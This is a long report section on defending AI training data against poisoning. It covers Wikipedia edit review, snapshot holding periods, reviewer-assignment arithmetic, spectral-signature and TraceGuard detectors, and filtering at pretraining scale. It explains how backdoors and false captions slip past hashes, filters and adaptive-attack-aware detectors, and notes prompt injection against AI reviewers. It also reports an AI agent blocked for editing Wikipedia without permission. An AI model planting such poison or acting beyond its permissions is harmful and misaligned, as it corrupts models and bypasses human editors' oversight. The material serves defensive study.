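Even basic information is often missing. In May 2026, the Hugging Face page for one of LAION's cleaned image lists showed "No dataset card yet" in place of documentation, although people had downloaded the list 1,781 times in the previous month. The page also named IDEFICS, a 2023 model, among those trained on the list, which cannot be right because LAION did not finish cleaning the data until 2024. The older dataset's address probably now leads to the cleaned version, so records that cite that address point to the wrong dataset. A hash in the lineage record would have prevented the confusion.

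Image datasets also lose information when their maintainers first assemble them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that the usual method keeps an image's URL and caption, but not the URL of the page where it appeared. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the original sources of LAION's images are often unknown. OpenSSF has described the same gap for models on public hubs, where nothing showed whether an upload matched what its creator had trained. Signing can let users check for that match, but it cannot recover a source that nobody recorded.

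The German academic collection shows that large datasets can include better records. When Idahl and colleagues merged identical texts, they kept the addresses and capture times of the copies, along with links to other versions from the same address. A cautious user could keep only texts that appeared in more than one of the half-yearly crawls. This would exclude text that was online only briefly, but it would also remove much of the collection, since only 32% of the web page texts and 58% of the PDF texts meet that condition.

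### A poisoned file that passes every check

Suppose that in January a stranger posts a photograph with a deliberately false caption on a hobby website. In March a maintainer's crawler collects both. The maintainer hashes the photograph and publishes an index with its address, caption and hash. The index has a valid signature, an entry in a public log, and a build record from a secure system. In June a developer downloads the photograph and checks its hash, along with the index's signature, log entry and build record.

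These checks give the developer strong evidence of integrity, meaning that the item is exactly what the maintainer released. They give no evidence of trustworthiness, or whether the item is safe to train on, because the poison was already there two months before the maintainer made the first record. The hash matches because the photograph has not changed since March. The signature is valid because the maintainer did sign the index, and the log shows that everyone received the same index. The build record correctly names the crawl. Even a content credential could be valid, since the photograph may be genuine and only the caption false.

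The hash defence that Carlini and colleagues describe assumes that the data was clean when the maintainer first saw it. *Trainwreck* likewise calls for a reference copy that is guaranteed to be clean. For much public data, nobody can give that guarantee. A hash of a Wikipedia snapshot would confirm that a user has the right file, even if that file contains bad edits. Comments, propaganda and fake documentation can also be on a page before a crawler copies it. Hash checks are an excellent defence against changes after release, but most of the suspected and confirmed cases so far do not involve such changes.

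Hashes become useful again once someone has identified a bad item, because they make exact copies easy to find. When LAION cleaned its largest image list, it matched the entries against lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. Others could then compare the old and new lists to clean their own copies. Specialists had already identified those illegal images, but no such list exists for the photograph with the false caption until somebody notices that the caption is wrong.

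## Can human review keep bad contributions out?

A false caption that passes every hash check stays in a dataset until somebody notices the error. Wikipedia's volunteers have been looking for errors like this for 25 years, and researchers have studied their work closely. The volunteers remove obvious damage quickly but are much slower to find plausible errors on subjects that few people follow, which are the kind a careful poisoner would try to write.

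### How Wikipedia reviews edits

Most edits to Wikipedia appear immediately, so most review happens after publication. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a page on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, sorts review by speed, from filters that act before publication to chance discoveries years later. The table adds three other controls.

| Layer | When it acts | How it works | Main weakness |
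|---|---|---|---|
| Edit filters | Before publication | Fixed rules reject edits that match known patterns | Rules cover only what someone expected |
| Automated reverting | Within seconds | A program undoes edits that are almost certainly vandalism | It ignores plausible edits |
| Fast patrolling | Seconds to minutes | Volunteers check recent changes and articles they follow | Some articles have no followers |
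| Slow patrolling | Days to years | An editor comes across the problem while doing something else | It depends on luck |
| Held edits | Before readers see the edit | An experienced editor approves it | Queues build up |
| Page protection | Before publication | Only established accounts can edit the page | Someone has to ask for it first |
| Blocks | After misconduct | An administrator bars an account or internet address | The person can open another account |

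The Foundation's tool, Automoderator, estimates the probability that an edit is vandalism and undoes the edit if that probability is above a threshold set by each community. Chris Albon, in remarks published on archive.tw, recalled a threshold of about 0.985 for the Turkish Wikipedia. The developers estimated on Wikimedia Phabricator that, at one setting, roughly 1% of the tool's reverts would be mistakes. A tool this cautious catches swear words and leaves debatable edits to people.

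Human reviewers could not keep bad contributions out alone. The English Wikipedia received about 700,000 edits in one January week, excluding new articles and bot edits. At 30 seconds per edit, checking them all would take more than 800 hours a day. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) cites an earlier study that found volunteers took nearly twice as long to revert malicious edits when an anti-vandalism bot temporarily stopped working.

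Page protection works best on pages that already attract trouble. On the English Wikipedia, the mildest common form limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits, and a stricter form requires 30 days and 500 edits. These rules stop casual vandals, but they don't cover obscure articles that nobody has thought to protect.

Holding edits for review protects readers better than it protects a corpus. The software stores a held edit as the newest version of the article, even though most readers still see the approved one. Anyone who copies the newest versions instead of the approved ones will therefore copy unapproved edits too.

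### Errors that stay for years

*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) summarises a 2016 study of known Wikipedia hoaxes. Editors caught 92% of them within a day, but 1% lasted more than a year, and the longer a hoax survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. Hoax articles also had fewer internal links and fewer readers than genuine ones. These figures are a best case because the sample could include only hoaxes that somebody eventually found.

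Copies of a page on other sites can also stay wrong after reviewers correct the original. In 2005 a false biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler stayed on Wikipedia for about four months. After editors replaced it, the false version remained for another three weeks on sites that copied Wikipedia's articles. A web crawl during those weeks could have collected a claim that Wikipedia had already removed.

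Citations to retracted research papers are a good test of how reviewers handle subtle errors, because they look legitimate on the page. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports on a study of 1,181 such citations on Wikipedia. Just over half were added before the journal retracted the paper. Editors corrected many of these quickly, but the median correction took 3.68 years.

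*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* found that the number of different people who had edited a page did not significantly predict how soon someone fixed a citation to a retracted paper. Specific warnings do seem to help. A program called RetractionBot compares citations with lists of retracted papers and flags matches, and an editor then works out what to change in the article. This is encouraging for known errors, but there is no comparable list for planted falsehoods that nobody has found yet.

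### Giving reviewers more time before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences against short-lived bad edits in Wikipedia's snapshots. Both give volunteers time to catch a bad edit before it reaches a training set.

The first is to copy articles in random order over a long period. Suppose the copying takes a time *T* and a bad edit made at the start stays up for a time *X*, which is shorter than *T*. Since the article's turn could come at any moment, the chance that the copy catches the edit is *X*/*T*. If editors take an average time *D* to detect bad edits, the share of articles that escape is about

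1 − *D*/*T*.

Carlini and colleagues put *D* at 2.5 hours for the English Wikipedia. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would therefore protect about 90% of articles. This is an average, and the risk varies widely with how long an edit lasts. An edit that lasts 15 minutes has only a 1% chance of entering the snapshot, while one that lasts the whole day is certain to get in.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia snapshot, it already took nearly a day to make, so copying the articles in random order would have added almost no time. Smaller encyclopedias would benefit less unless they deliberately slowed their copying. If copying took five hours and detecting a bad edit still took 2.5 hours on average, random order would protect only half the articles.

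The second defence is a holding period. The maintainer copies the articles, waits, applies any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime, and only then releases the snapshot. On the English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The maintainer should ignore changes from other editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete accurate material.

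The 90% figure, like the 92% of known hoaxes caught within a day, is based only on bad edits that somebody eventually found, so it doesn't measure the chance of catching a falsehood designed to look ordinary.

Random order is also less effective if an attacker uses Sybil accounts to restore an edit after its removal, because each restoration adds to the time the edit spends on the page. Administrators can protect the page if they notice the pattern. Restoring an edit during a holding period achieves nothing, because the maintainer has already copied the article and applies only trusted editors' changes. Both defences depend on enough people watching. A rarely edited article may wait far longer than the average of 2.5 hours for a correction.

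Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, but the paper describes no resulting change to Wikipedia's snapshots. A developer who uses the snapshots should therefore check how Wikimedia now makes them before assuming that either defence is in place.

Developers can also create their own holding period. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so they can take a snapshot a few weeks old and leave out edits that volunteers have since reverted. The articles would be slightly out of date, but Olmo 3's developers used a Wikipedia snapshot that was more than two years old.

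### Who gets to approve a contribution?

Projects that collect data directly have an advantage over Wikipedia, because they can review a contribution before it enters an approved dataset. Common Voice normally counts a recording as valid when at least two listeners have approved it and approvals outnumber rejections. Users of the dataset can leave out recordings that nobody has validated yet. The review is also fairly simple, because listeners judge whether the speaker read the displayed sentence correctly.

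A second opinion is less useful in OpenAssistant and LMArena than in Common Voice. OpenAssistant's volunteers judged one another's messages and ranked competing replies, and honest people can disagree about which reply is better. On LMArena, visitors' preferences are themselves the data, so there is often no correct answer to check a vote against.

How a project assigns its reviewers matters as much as how many it has. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of the reviewer accounts, and the project picks two reviewers at random for each contribution. If both must approve, the chance that both are hostile is

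0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Requiring unanimous approval also lets any single hostile reviewer block good work. The table compares several rules, assuming that honest reviewers never make mistakes and that hostile ones always approve poison and reject everything else.

| Rule | Poison accepted | Good contribution rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 19% |
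| At least two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two votes out of three seems a sensible compromise for a project worried about sabotage as well as poisoning. Under the stricter two-reviewer rule, an attacker would need to submit about 25,000 poisoned contributions to get 250 accepted, and the project would almost certainly notice the roughly 24,750 rejections.

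None of this protection exists if reviewers choose what they review. Two hostile accounts can then approve each other's contributions, whether they make up 10% of the reviewers or 0.01%. Wikipedia's patrollers choose their own work, but their approval is never final because another editor can revert the text later. A published dataset usually offers no such chance to remove bad text.

Random assignment also doesn't make reviewers better at spotting poison. If 10% of reviewers are colluding with the attacker and honest reviewers miss a certain kind of poison 30% of the time, a randomly chosen reviewer has a 37% chance of approving it (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3). Two reviewers who err independently would both approve it about 14% of the time. But poison that fools one honest reviewer will often fool another, so the true figure could be as high as 31%. In that case, better instructions or expert reviewers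 would help more than stricter rules against collusion.

The assumption that an attacker controls only 10% of accounts depends on how hard it is to open them. If anyone can create a reviewer account in a minute, the hostile share can grow quickly. Projects can limit reviewing to accounts with some history of accepted work, which makes each Sybil account slower and harder to build. This helps against spammers, but the XZ Utils attack showed that a patient person can earn trust in order to abuse it.

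Wikipedia's mentoring system shows that random assignment can work among volunteers, but also that many requests can go unanswered. The system assigns each new account a mentor at random, giving more newcomers to mentors who say they can take more. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) examined 42,316 questions that newcomers had sent to their mentors and found that about 26% never got a reply. If two randomly chosen reviewers each independently responded three-quarters of the time, both would respond to only 56% of contributions. A project would need to replace the missing reviewers at random, so that hostile volunteers could not put themselves forward as replacements.

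Another option is to find Sybil accounts, which Wikipedians call sockpuppets, after they have acted. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) distinguishes accounts that one person runs at the same time from ban evasion, in which someone opens a new account after losing an old one. Accounts run at the same time can mislead reviewers by supporting one another's edits and creating the appearance of agreement.

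Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first look for places where the overall pattern of ratings departs from normal, then check which accounts keep appearing there. In one test, they kept the manipulation the same but concentrated it in fewer accounts. Their measure of how well account scores separate manipulators from others rose from 0.500, which is no better than guessing, to 0.797. Reused accounts are therefore easier to spot, but if an attacker has a large supply of fresh accounts, each one remains hard to identify. The project could still discard ratings from the affected places without knowing who was responsible.

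### The load of AI-written contributions

A language model can write a convincing encyclopedia article in seconds, but a volunteer still has to check it sentence by sentence. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI-generated text makes up a growing share of new Wikipedia articles. It also cites research showing that AI makes complex editing tasks easier for contributors, while other editors must evaluate the results.

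The number of people available to review contributions has not kept up with Wikipedia's growth. According to Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers*, the English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 contributors since 2010, while it passed 7 million articles in May 2025. The number of administrators, who can delete articles and block accounts, fell from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800.

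Reviewers spend much of their checking time on false citations. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage about a beetle species that cited real German and French sources. Neither source supported the text, and the French one was about a different organism. A reviewer who only checked that the sources existed would have approved the passage.

Cited sources may also be unreliable. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikimedia worked with the French news outlet Next, which had identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. As with retracted papers, a list of suspect sources let volunteers find problems without searching article by article.

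Few of these contributors are likely trying to change a model, so most of this material is not data poisoning. But it makes poisoning easier to hide, because a deliberate falsehood now arrives among thousands of careless ones that read much the same. Checking the careless ones also leaves reviewers less time for other work.

Wikipedia's communities have responded by tightening their rules. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia made it easier to delete unreviewed AI-generated articles, and in March 2026 it banned using language models to write or rewrite article text. Editors may still use them to correct their own prose or help with translation. The Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Rules vary among the other language editions.

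Enforcement is difficult because software cannot reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. As 林 explains, a high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify speedy deletion on the English Wikipedia. Volunteers also look at the sources and the editor's other contributions. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an interview study, found that even experienced editors faced false accusations. One participant said that "being called out wrongly infuriated me."

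The bans are best seen as a way to reduce reviewers' workload. They give reviewers grounds to remove careless text without disproving every claim in it, but a poisoner can write by hand or edit a model's output until it no longer looks suspicious. Poisoners can also get around limits on volume. In October 2026 arXiv, which publishes research papers before formal review, restricted each submitter to two papers a month. This slows down someone using one identity, but a poisoner who can obtain many can largely avoid the limit.

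AI can also help reviewers. Le Dico des Ados, a French online dictionary written by teenagers, has few patrollers and a lot of vandalism. A talk at Wikimania (2026), the annual conference of Wikipedia's contributors, described a bot that passes each change to a language model and sends suspicious ones to a chat channel, where a human moderator can revert them with one click. This limits the harm from the model's mistakes if moderators also check a sample of the edits the model doesn't flag.

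A language model that reviews contributions may be harder to run on a large site. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a vandalism detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, which receives about ten edits a second. The detector had to keep up on ordinary processors, which ruled out most language models at the time. Falling costs may change that, but the quality of the reviews is a separate problem. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites evidence that models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy differently from its editors. An attacker could also try to influence a model's verdict through prompt injection, by putting instructions in the submitted text.

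For now, Wikipedia keeps people in charge of the text. In June 2026, its co-founder Jimmy Wales said AI agents might alert editors to obscure news but should not edit articles directly (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). The same report describes an AI agent that Wikipedia had blocked for editing without permission.

### What stricter review costs

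Almost every defence discussed so far treats new accounts with more suspicion than old ones. This is reasonable because new accounts are easy to create, but nearly all future reviewers also start with one. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2011 study which found that reverts by experienced editors made newcomers less likely to stay, even when the reverts were justified. A project that rejects too many beginners will eventually have fewer people to check its data.

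Explaining the rules can help a little. Zhou and colleagues compared newcomers who got a reply to a question they asked a mentor with similar newcomers who got none. In the two weeks after a reply, 22% edited an article, compared with an estimated 20% without one. The difference rose to 3.4 percentage points among people who had asked about rules and norms. The researchers adjusted for 164 characteristics, but the study was not randomised, so some other difference between the groups could account for part of the effect.

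Correcting problems before publication seems more promising. Wikipedia's Reference Check feature prompts people who add new text to include a source before saving. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* reports that people who saw the prompt were 2.2 times as likely to publish new text that had a source and survived for 48 hours. Reverts of new content fell by 8.6%. An attacker can still supply a misleading source, but the prompt helps honest newcomers avoid some rejections and gives reviewers a source to check.

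Language communities with few moderators face a harder choice, because strict review can create a backlog that nobody clears. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* reports that 68% of the Swedish Wikipedia's revisions from October 2024 remained unreviewed, though the Wikimedia Foundation's software rated most of them low-risk. In the German and Polish editions, a noticeable share of unreviewed edits looked riskier, so even fairly large communities can fall behind.

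Some Wikipedia editions also contain far more text than their volunteers could have written or checked. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), automated tools generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated over a million in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Much of this text may be harmless, but there may also be no one watching it. An edition's article count is therefore a poor guide to how carefully people have reviewed it.

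Developers who use these smaller editions could hold their snapshots for longer than a day, since corrections take longer to arrive. But waiting helps only if somebody is checking the edits. If nobody is, developers would do better to pay speakers of the language to review a random sample of articles, and to use less of the edition if the reviewers find many errors.

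## Can filters and anomaly detectors find poison?

Nobody can read a whole web crawl, so software decides which pages stay in a pretraining corpus. Developers designed most of this software to find bad writing. Researchers have also built poison detectors, and some do well in experiments. However, there appears to be no public test of one on a full-size pretraining corpus, where a few hundred poisoned documents could be mixed in with billions of clean ones.

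### What ordinary curation removes

Graf and colleagues tested typical filters on planted comments. The filters drop pages that break fixed rules or come from blocked addresses, check each page's language, and require a minimum quality score that varies by topic. Another program removes duplicates.

Developers often train the quality model to recognise a stand-in for quality, such as educational value or resemblance to Wikipedia. The model does not check whether the text is true. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter.

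The filters also assess each page as a whole, and Graf and colleagues note that nobody designed them to catch an adversary. Removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived, presumably because the articles around them were all different. A program that compared passages would be more likely to detect the same comment on thousands of pages, but it would have to ignore harmless repetition such as cookie notices.

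High scores can even multiply poison. Olmo 3's developers repeated some high-scoring pages seven times, so any poisoned comment left in one of those pages would have appeared seven times.

Machine rewriting changes the text instead of sorting pages, which makes it more useful against some kinds of poison. In the test by Graf and colleagues, it removed nearly all garbled text but left about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Where the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger rarely survived, but the harmful content did in 70% of documents. Most of these documents could therefore no longer teach a model to connect the two, though it could still learn from the harmful text that remained. That is probably an improvement, since safety training works fairly well against harmful answers that a model gives without a trigger. The trigger in this test was a meaningless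 string, so the result may not apply to ordinary-looking triggers.

### Spectral signatures

Poison detectors mostly look for examples that differ measurably from the rest. The mathematics of one of the best-known methods, from 2018, helps explain why small amounts of poison are so hard to find.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied models that label pictures as, for example, "bird" or "cat". The poisoned pictures carried a small mark and a wrong label, so that the model would learn to give that label to anything with the mark. The model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Because the mark alone predicts the label, training pushes the model to represent it strongly. The representations of the marked pictures therefore form a group apart from those of the correctly labeled pictures with the same label. The raw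 pixels did not show this separation clearly enough to be useful.

The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, take the representation *R*(*x*ᵢ) of every picture and subtract the average, *R̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most.
4. Give each picture the score τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Discard the pictures with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

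To see why *v* should point towards the poison, let ε be the poisoned share of the pictures under one label, and let Δ be the difference between the average poisoned and the average clean representation. Assume that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Mixing the groups then adds

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance in the direction of Δ. If this is large compared with σ², the direction of greatest variation lies close to Δ and the poisoned pictures get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

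‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 4,900σ apart with 250 poisoned examples in a billion. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the researchers chose the constant 6 fairly arbitrarily. But detection is still harder when poison is rarer. A gap of 11σ adds 5.7σ² to the variance at 5% poison but only 0.00003σ² at 250 in a billion, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between documents.

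Tran and colleagues tested the method on a standard collection with 5,000 pictures for each of ten labels, adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one label. Before filtering, the backdoor worked on between 74% and 99.9% of marked pictures in their 16 main tests. The method removed every poisoned picture in nine tests and most of them in the other seven. The retrained models gave the attacker's label to marked pictures about as rarely as a model trained on clean data did.

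However, the method discards many clean pictures because it cannot identify which label contains the poison and so removes pictures from all ten. It removed about 3,750 pictures, of which at most 250 were poisoned, so it discarded at least 14 clean pictures for every poisoned one. The user must also supply an upper limit on the amount of poison.

Splitting the data by label made the poison much easier to find, because the 250 poisoned pictures were 0.5% of the whole collection but 5% of the pictures with one label. Pretraining text has no labels. Developers could group pages by topic or website instead, but this would help only if the poison were concentrated in a few groups.

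Attackers soon found poison that left no such gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test with 100 poisoned pictures among 800. The method flagged 135 pictures, and in most cases none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which label to examine. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) lists later refinements, including SPECTRE, a 2021 method that uses a more robust estimate of normal variation to make poison stand out.

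Code raises a different difficulty because, as *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) explains, representations of code vary more than those of images and signs of a backdoor may not lie along one direction. A reliable detection method for code would be valuable, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tried on code models succeeded completely, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

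### Other ways to find suspicious examples

Clustering also uses representations. It groups the examples under each label and treats a small, separate cluster as suspicious. Like spectral signatures, it depends on a gap between poisoned and clean examples, and the defender usually has to train a model on the suspect data first.

Influence estimates approximate how a model's output would change if a training example were added or removed (*IF-GUIDE*, 2025). Calculating them doesn't require retraining the model each time. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned a summarising model on suspect data and estimated how much each example affected its results on 1,000 clean documents. They then checked the meaning of the most influential examples. For models with 400 million parameters, the estimates took less than an hour on one graphics card.

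This approach suits poison that distorts summaries of ordinary documents, but it is less suited to backdoors because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean test documents, an objection Tran and colleagues also raised in 2018. Pretraining would also require much more computation, since the program would have to work out how each of billions of documents affects a far larger model.

Scoring text for anomalies takes less computation. The usual score is perplexity, which is high for gibberish. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested it on web text that AI research agents retrieve, comparing 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 clean ones of the same length. The planted snippets tended to have lower perplexity, so a filter that discarded high scores would have removed honest comments more often than poison. A filter that discarded low scores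 would also have worked poorly. In a random pair of one planted and one clean snippet, the planted one would have the lower perplexity less than 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These snippets were not training data, but the same problem could arise in any corpus where attackers write more carefully than ordinary contributors.

An AI judge is a language model used to flag suspicious examples. It can take meaning into account, which a perplexity filter can't, but it takes a lot of compute. It also normally evaluates one example at a time, so it can miss poison made up of examples that are harmless individually and only form a pattern together.

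For code, developers can also use static analysis, in which a program searches source code for known kinds of security flaw without running the code or training a model. They don't need to guess the contributor's intentions, because insecure code is a bad training example whether someone planted the flaw or introduced it by accident.

### Two tests from September 2026

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a project that collects questions and answers from the public and fine-tunes a model on them. The poison was meant to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics, then tried three text anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers, and both together. Each detector flagged the strangest 2% of the examples, which was roughly the share that was poisoned, a number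 a real defender would not know.

Five of the nine settings found no poison at all. The best result came from a detector called CVDD, which learns what normal text in the dataset looks like. Applied to the answers alone, it had a recall of 38.8%, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The latter figure is called precision. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

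F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.378

Removing 39 of the 100 poisoned examples would probably not have stopped the attack. In a separate run with only 50, an attacker could get one model to reproduce 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison.

Furukawa and Oprea also tried an AI judge, which found 4.1% of the poison. Only 1.7% of its flags were correct, so picking examples at random would have worked about as well. They had asked it about topics such as relevance, safety and confidentiality, but the poison was ordinary-looking mathematics. A better-informed judge might do better, but *Phantom Transfer* reports a fine-tuning attack that withstood 11 dataset-level defences, including clustering, spectral methods, rewriting and a judge with a full description of the attack. However, most of the paper's datasets were entirely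 poisoned, so detectors had no clean majority for comparison.

The results for image datasets are much more encouraging. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the fact that a small number of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. These examples are likely to share something, such as a phrase or a false association, that a program can find by comparing examples across the whole dataset.

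One filter for captioned images uses six measures. One measure checks whether an image's caption resembles those of the ten most similar images. Another finds phrases that recur in many captions. No single measure exposes every attack, so the filter combines them into five rankings and looks for examples in the top tenth of several. It calculates how many examples to remove and does not need to train a model on the data first.

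Li and colleagues tested it against 19 attack configurations. The table compares its average results with those of VDC, the rival with the highest recall, which uses AI models to check whether images and texts agree. The table also includes the fine-tuning results, with false positive rates derived from the published precision and recall. The two pairs of rows use different data and attacks, so they do not show which method is best overall.

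| Detector | Data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | Images with text, 19 attack configurations | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | The same | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CVDD, answers only | Mathematics questions and answers | 38.8% | about 1.3% |
| AI judge | The same | 4.1% | about 4.7% |

In 13 configurations, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the filtered data. But high recall did not always stop an attack. One attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%, even though the filter caught 91% of the poison. When the researchers removed all of the poison in a control experiment, the success rate fell to 1.6%, so the 9% that the filter missed was enough to sustain the attack.

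The filter also has serious limits. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter caught none of it at any of the four rates they tried below 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. This is puzzling because the filter caught all the poison in the main test of the same attack, where the published removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. The filter's performance may depend as much on the make-up of the dataset as on the amount of poison.

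The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets with a single source, and 20% from an unpoisoned dataset that mixed several. In the mixed dataset, it removed 41% of the examples from CC3M but only 6% of those from another source. It could therefore change what a model learns about even when there is no attack to stop.

An attacker who knows how the filter works can sometimes avoid it. Adapting one attack cut the filter's recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Adapted versions of two other attacks mostly either remained easy to detect or lost much of their effect. This partly supports the researchers' idea that poison cannot hide its shared patterns without becoming weaker, but the idea clearly does not always hold.

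It is also unclear whether the method scales to much larger datasets. The researchers timed parts of it on up to about 600,000 examples, and Re-LAION-5B is roughly 9,000 times larger. The method also relies on comparing images with their texts, so using it on plain web text would require redesigning most of its measures.

### Searching a billion documents

Even a far more precise detector would struggle with pretraining data because almost all of it is clean. Imagine a corpus of a billion documents that contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag

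0.9 × 250 = 225 poisoned documents

and

0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean ones.

Only about one flagged document in 4,400 would be poisoned. One person would need more than eight working years to read all the flagged documents at a minute each. The next table shows results for the same detector on the fine-tuning data from Furukawa and Oprea's study, and then for a second, equally good detector that rechecks everything the first one flagged in the large corpus.

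| Data | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Poisoned share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned, 5,040 clean | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 250 poisoned in a billion | 225 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| The same, after a second detector | about 200 | 1,000 | 17% |

The same detector would therefore be excellent for a small collection of volunteer conversations but nearly useless for identifying individual poisoned pages in a crawl. For half of its flags in the crawl to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one in every 4.4 million clean documents.

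The second detector helps a great deal, but the 17% figure holds only if the two make unrelated mistakes. Two detectors that look for unusual writing will tend to flag the same odd but legitimate pages. Detectors that rely on different evidence, such as a page's wording and its website's history, make a better pair.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. A developer who only wants cleaner data could delete them all. Losing a million clean documents would shrink the corpus by just 0.1%, and Olmo 3's filters had already discarded about 85% of the documents from its web crawls. The main danger is that the losses fall unevenly, as they did with CC3M. If a detector flags a dialect or an obscure subject as anomalous, the same communities will lose writing every time.

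The flags would be far less useful for showing that an attack had happened or for deciding which contributors to block, because almost every contributor flagged would be innocent.

In this example, the detector misses 25 poisoned documents. That would probably be too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, which did not work with 100. An attacker could plant more, but that takes effort. If a filter has recall *r* and catches each document independently, an attacker needs

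1 / (1 − *r*)

times as many documents to get the same number through. At 90% recall, that is ten times as many. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because such small amounts of poison can work. This is right for a developer who wants a guarantee, but it understates the value of making an attack ten times as large, which would also make it easier to notice. The calculation is optimistic in another way, because similar documents tend to pass or fail together. A filter with 90% recall on average might catch all of one attack and almost none of the next.

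### Using information about the source

Since poison can read like ordinary prose, it helps to consider a document's source as well as its content. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. A developer who kept only one in ten documents from sites where anyone can post would keep an average of 25 out of 250 poisoned documents on those sites, without having to identify any of them.

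The same rule would discard nine-tenths of the honest writing on those sites. That could greatly reduce the text available for small languages and specialist subjects, much of which may be on forums and personal sites. Trusted sources can also carry unsafe content. A well-run newspaper may have an unmoderated comment section, and Wikipedia articles have cited the Pravda network.

Graf and colleagues suggest that text extraction should recognise comments within a page and either remove them or filter them separately. This looks practical, since few pages have comments, and about 85% of a large sample of those that do used a single system, WordPress. Developers could treat each comment section as a separate document, so that a good article no longer helped its comments pass the filter. But they would need a different rule for forums and question-and-answer sites, where contributions from strangers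 are the main content.

Separating comments also makes compute-heavy checks more practical. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* estimates that having a language model screen every web address retrieved by three research agents would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%. Screening only user-contributed text would increase it by 7% to 11%. The proportions would differ in a training corpus, but a developer who knows which text users contributed could likewise reserve the most careful screening for it.

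Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. Common Crawl's monthly releases already provide the copies needed. A developer could leave out comments until they had been on a page for several months, which would give moderators time to delete spam, much like a holding period for Wikipedia edits. The delay wouldn't help with comments on abandoned sites, which have no moderator. A strict rule would also remove a lot of legitimate text, because many texts appear in only one crawl, including most of the web page texts in the German academic collection.

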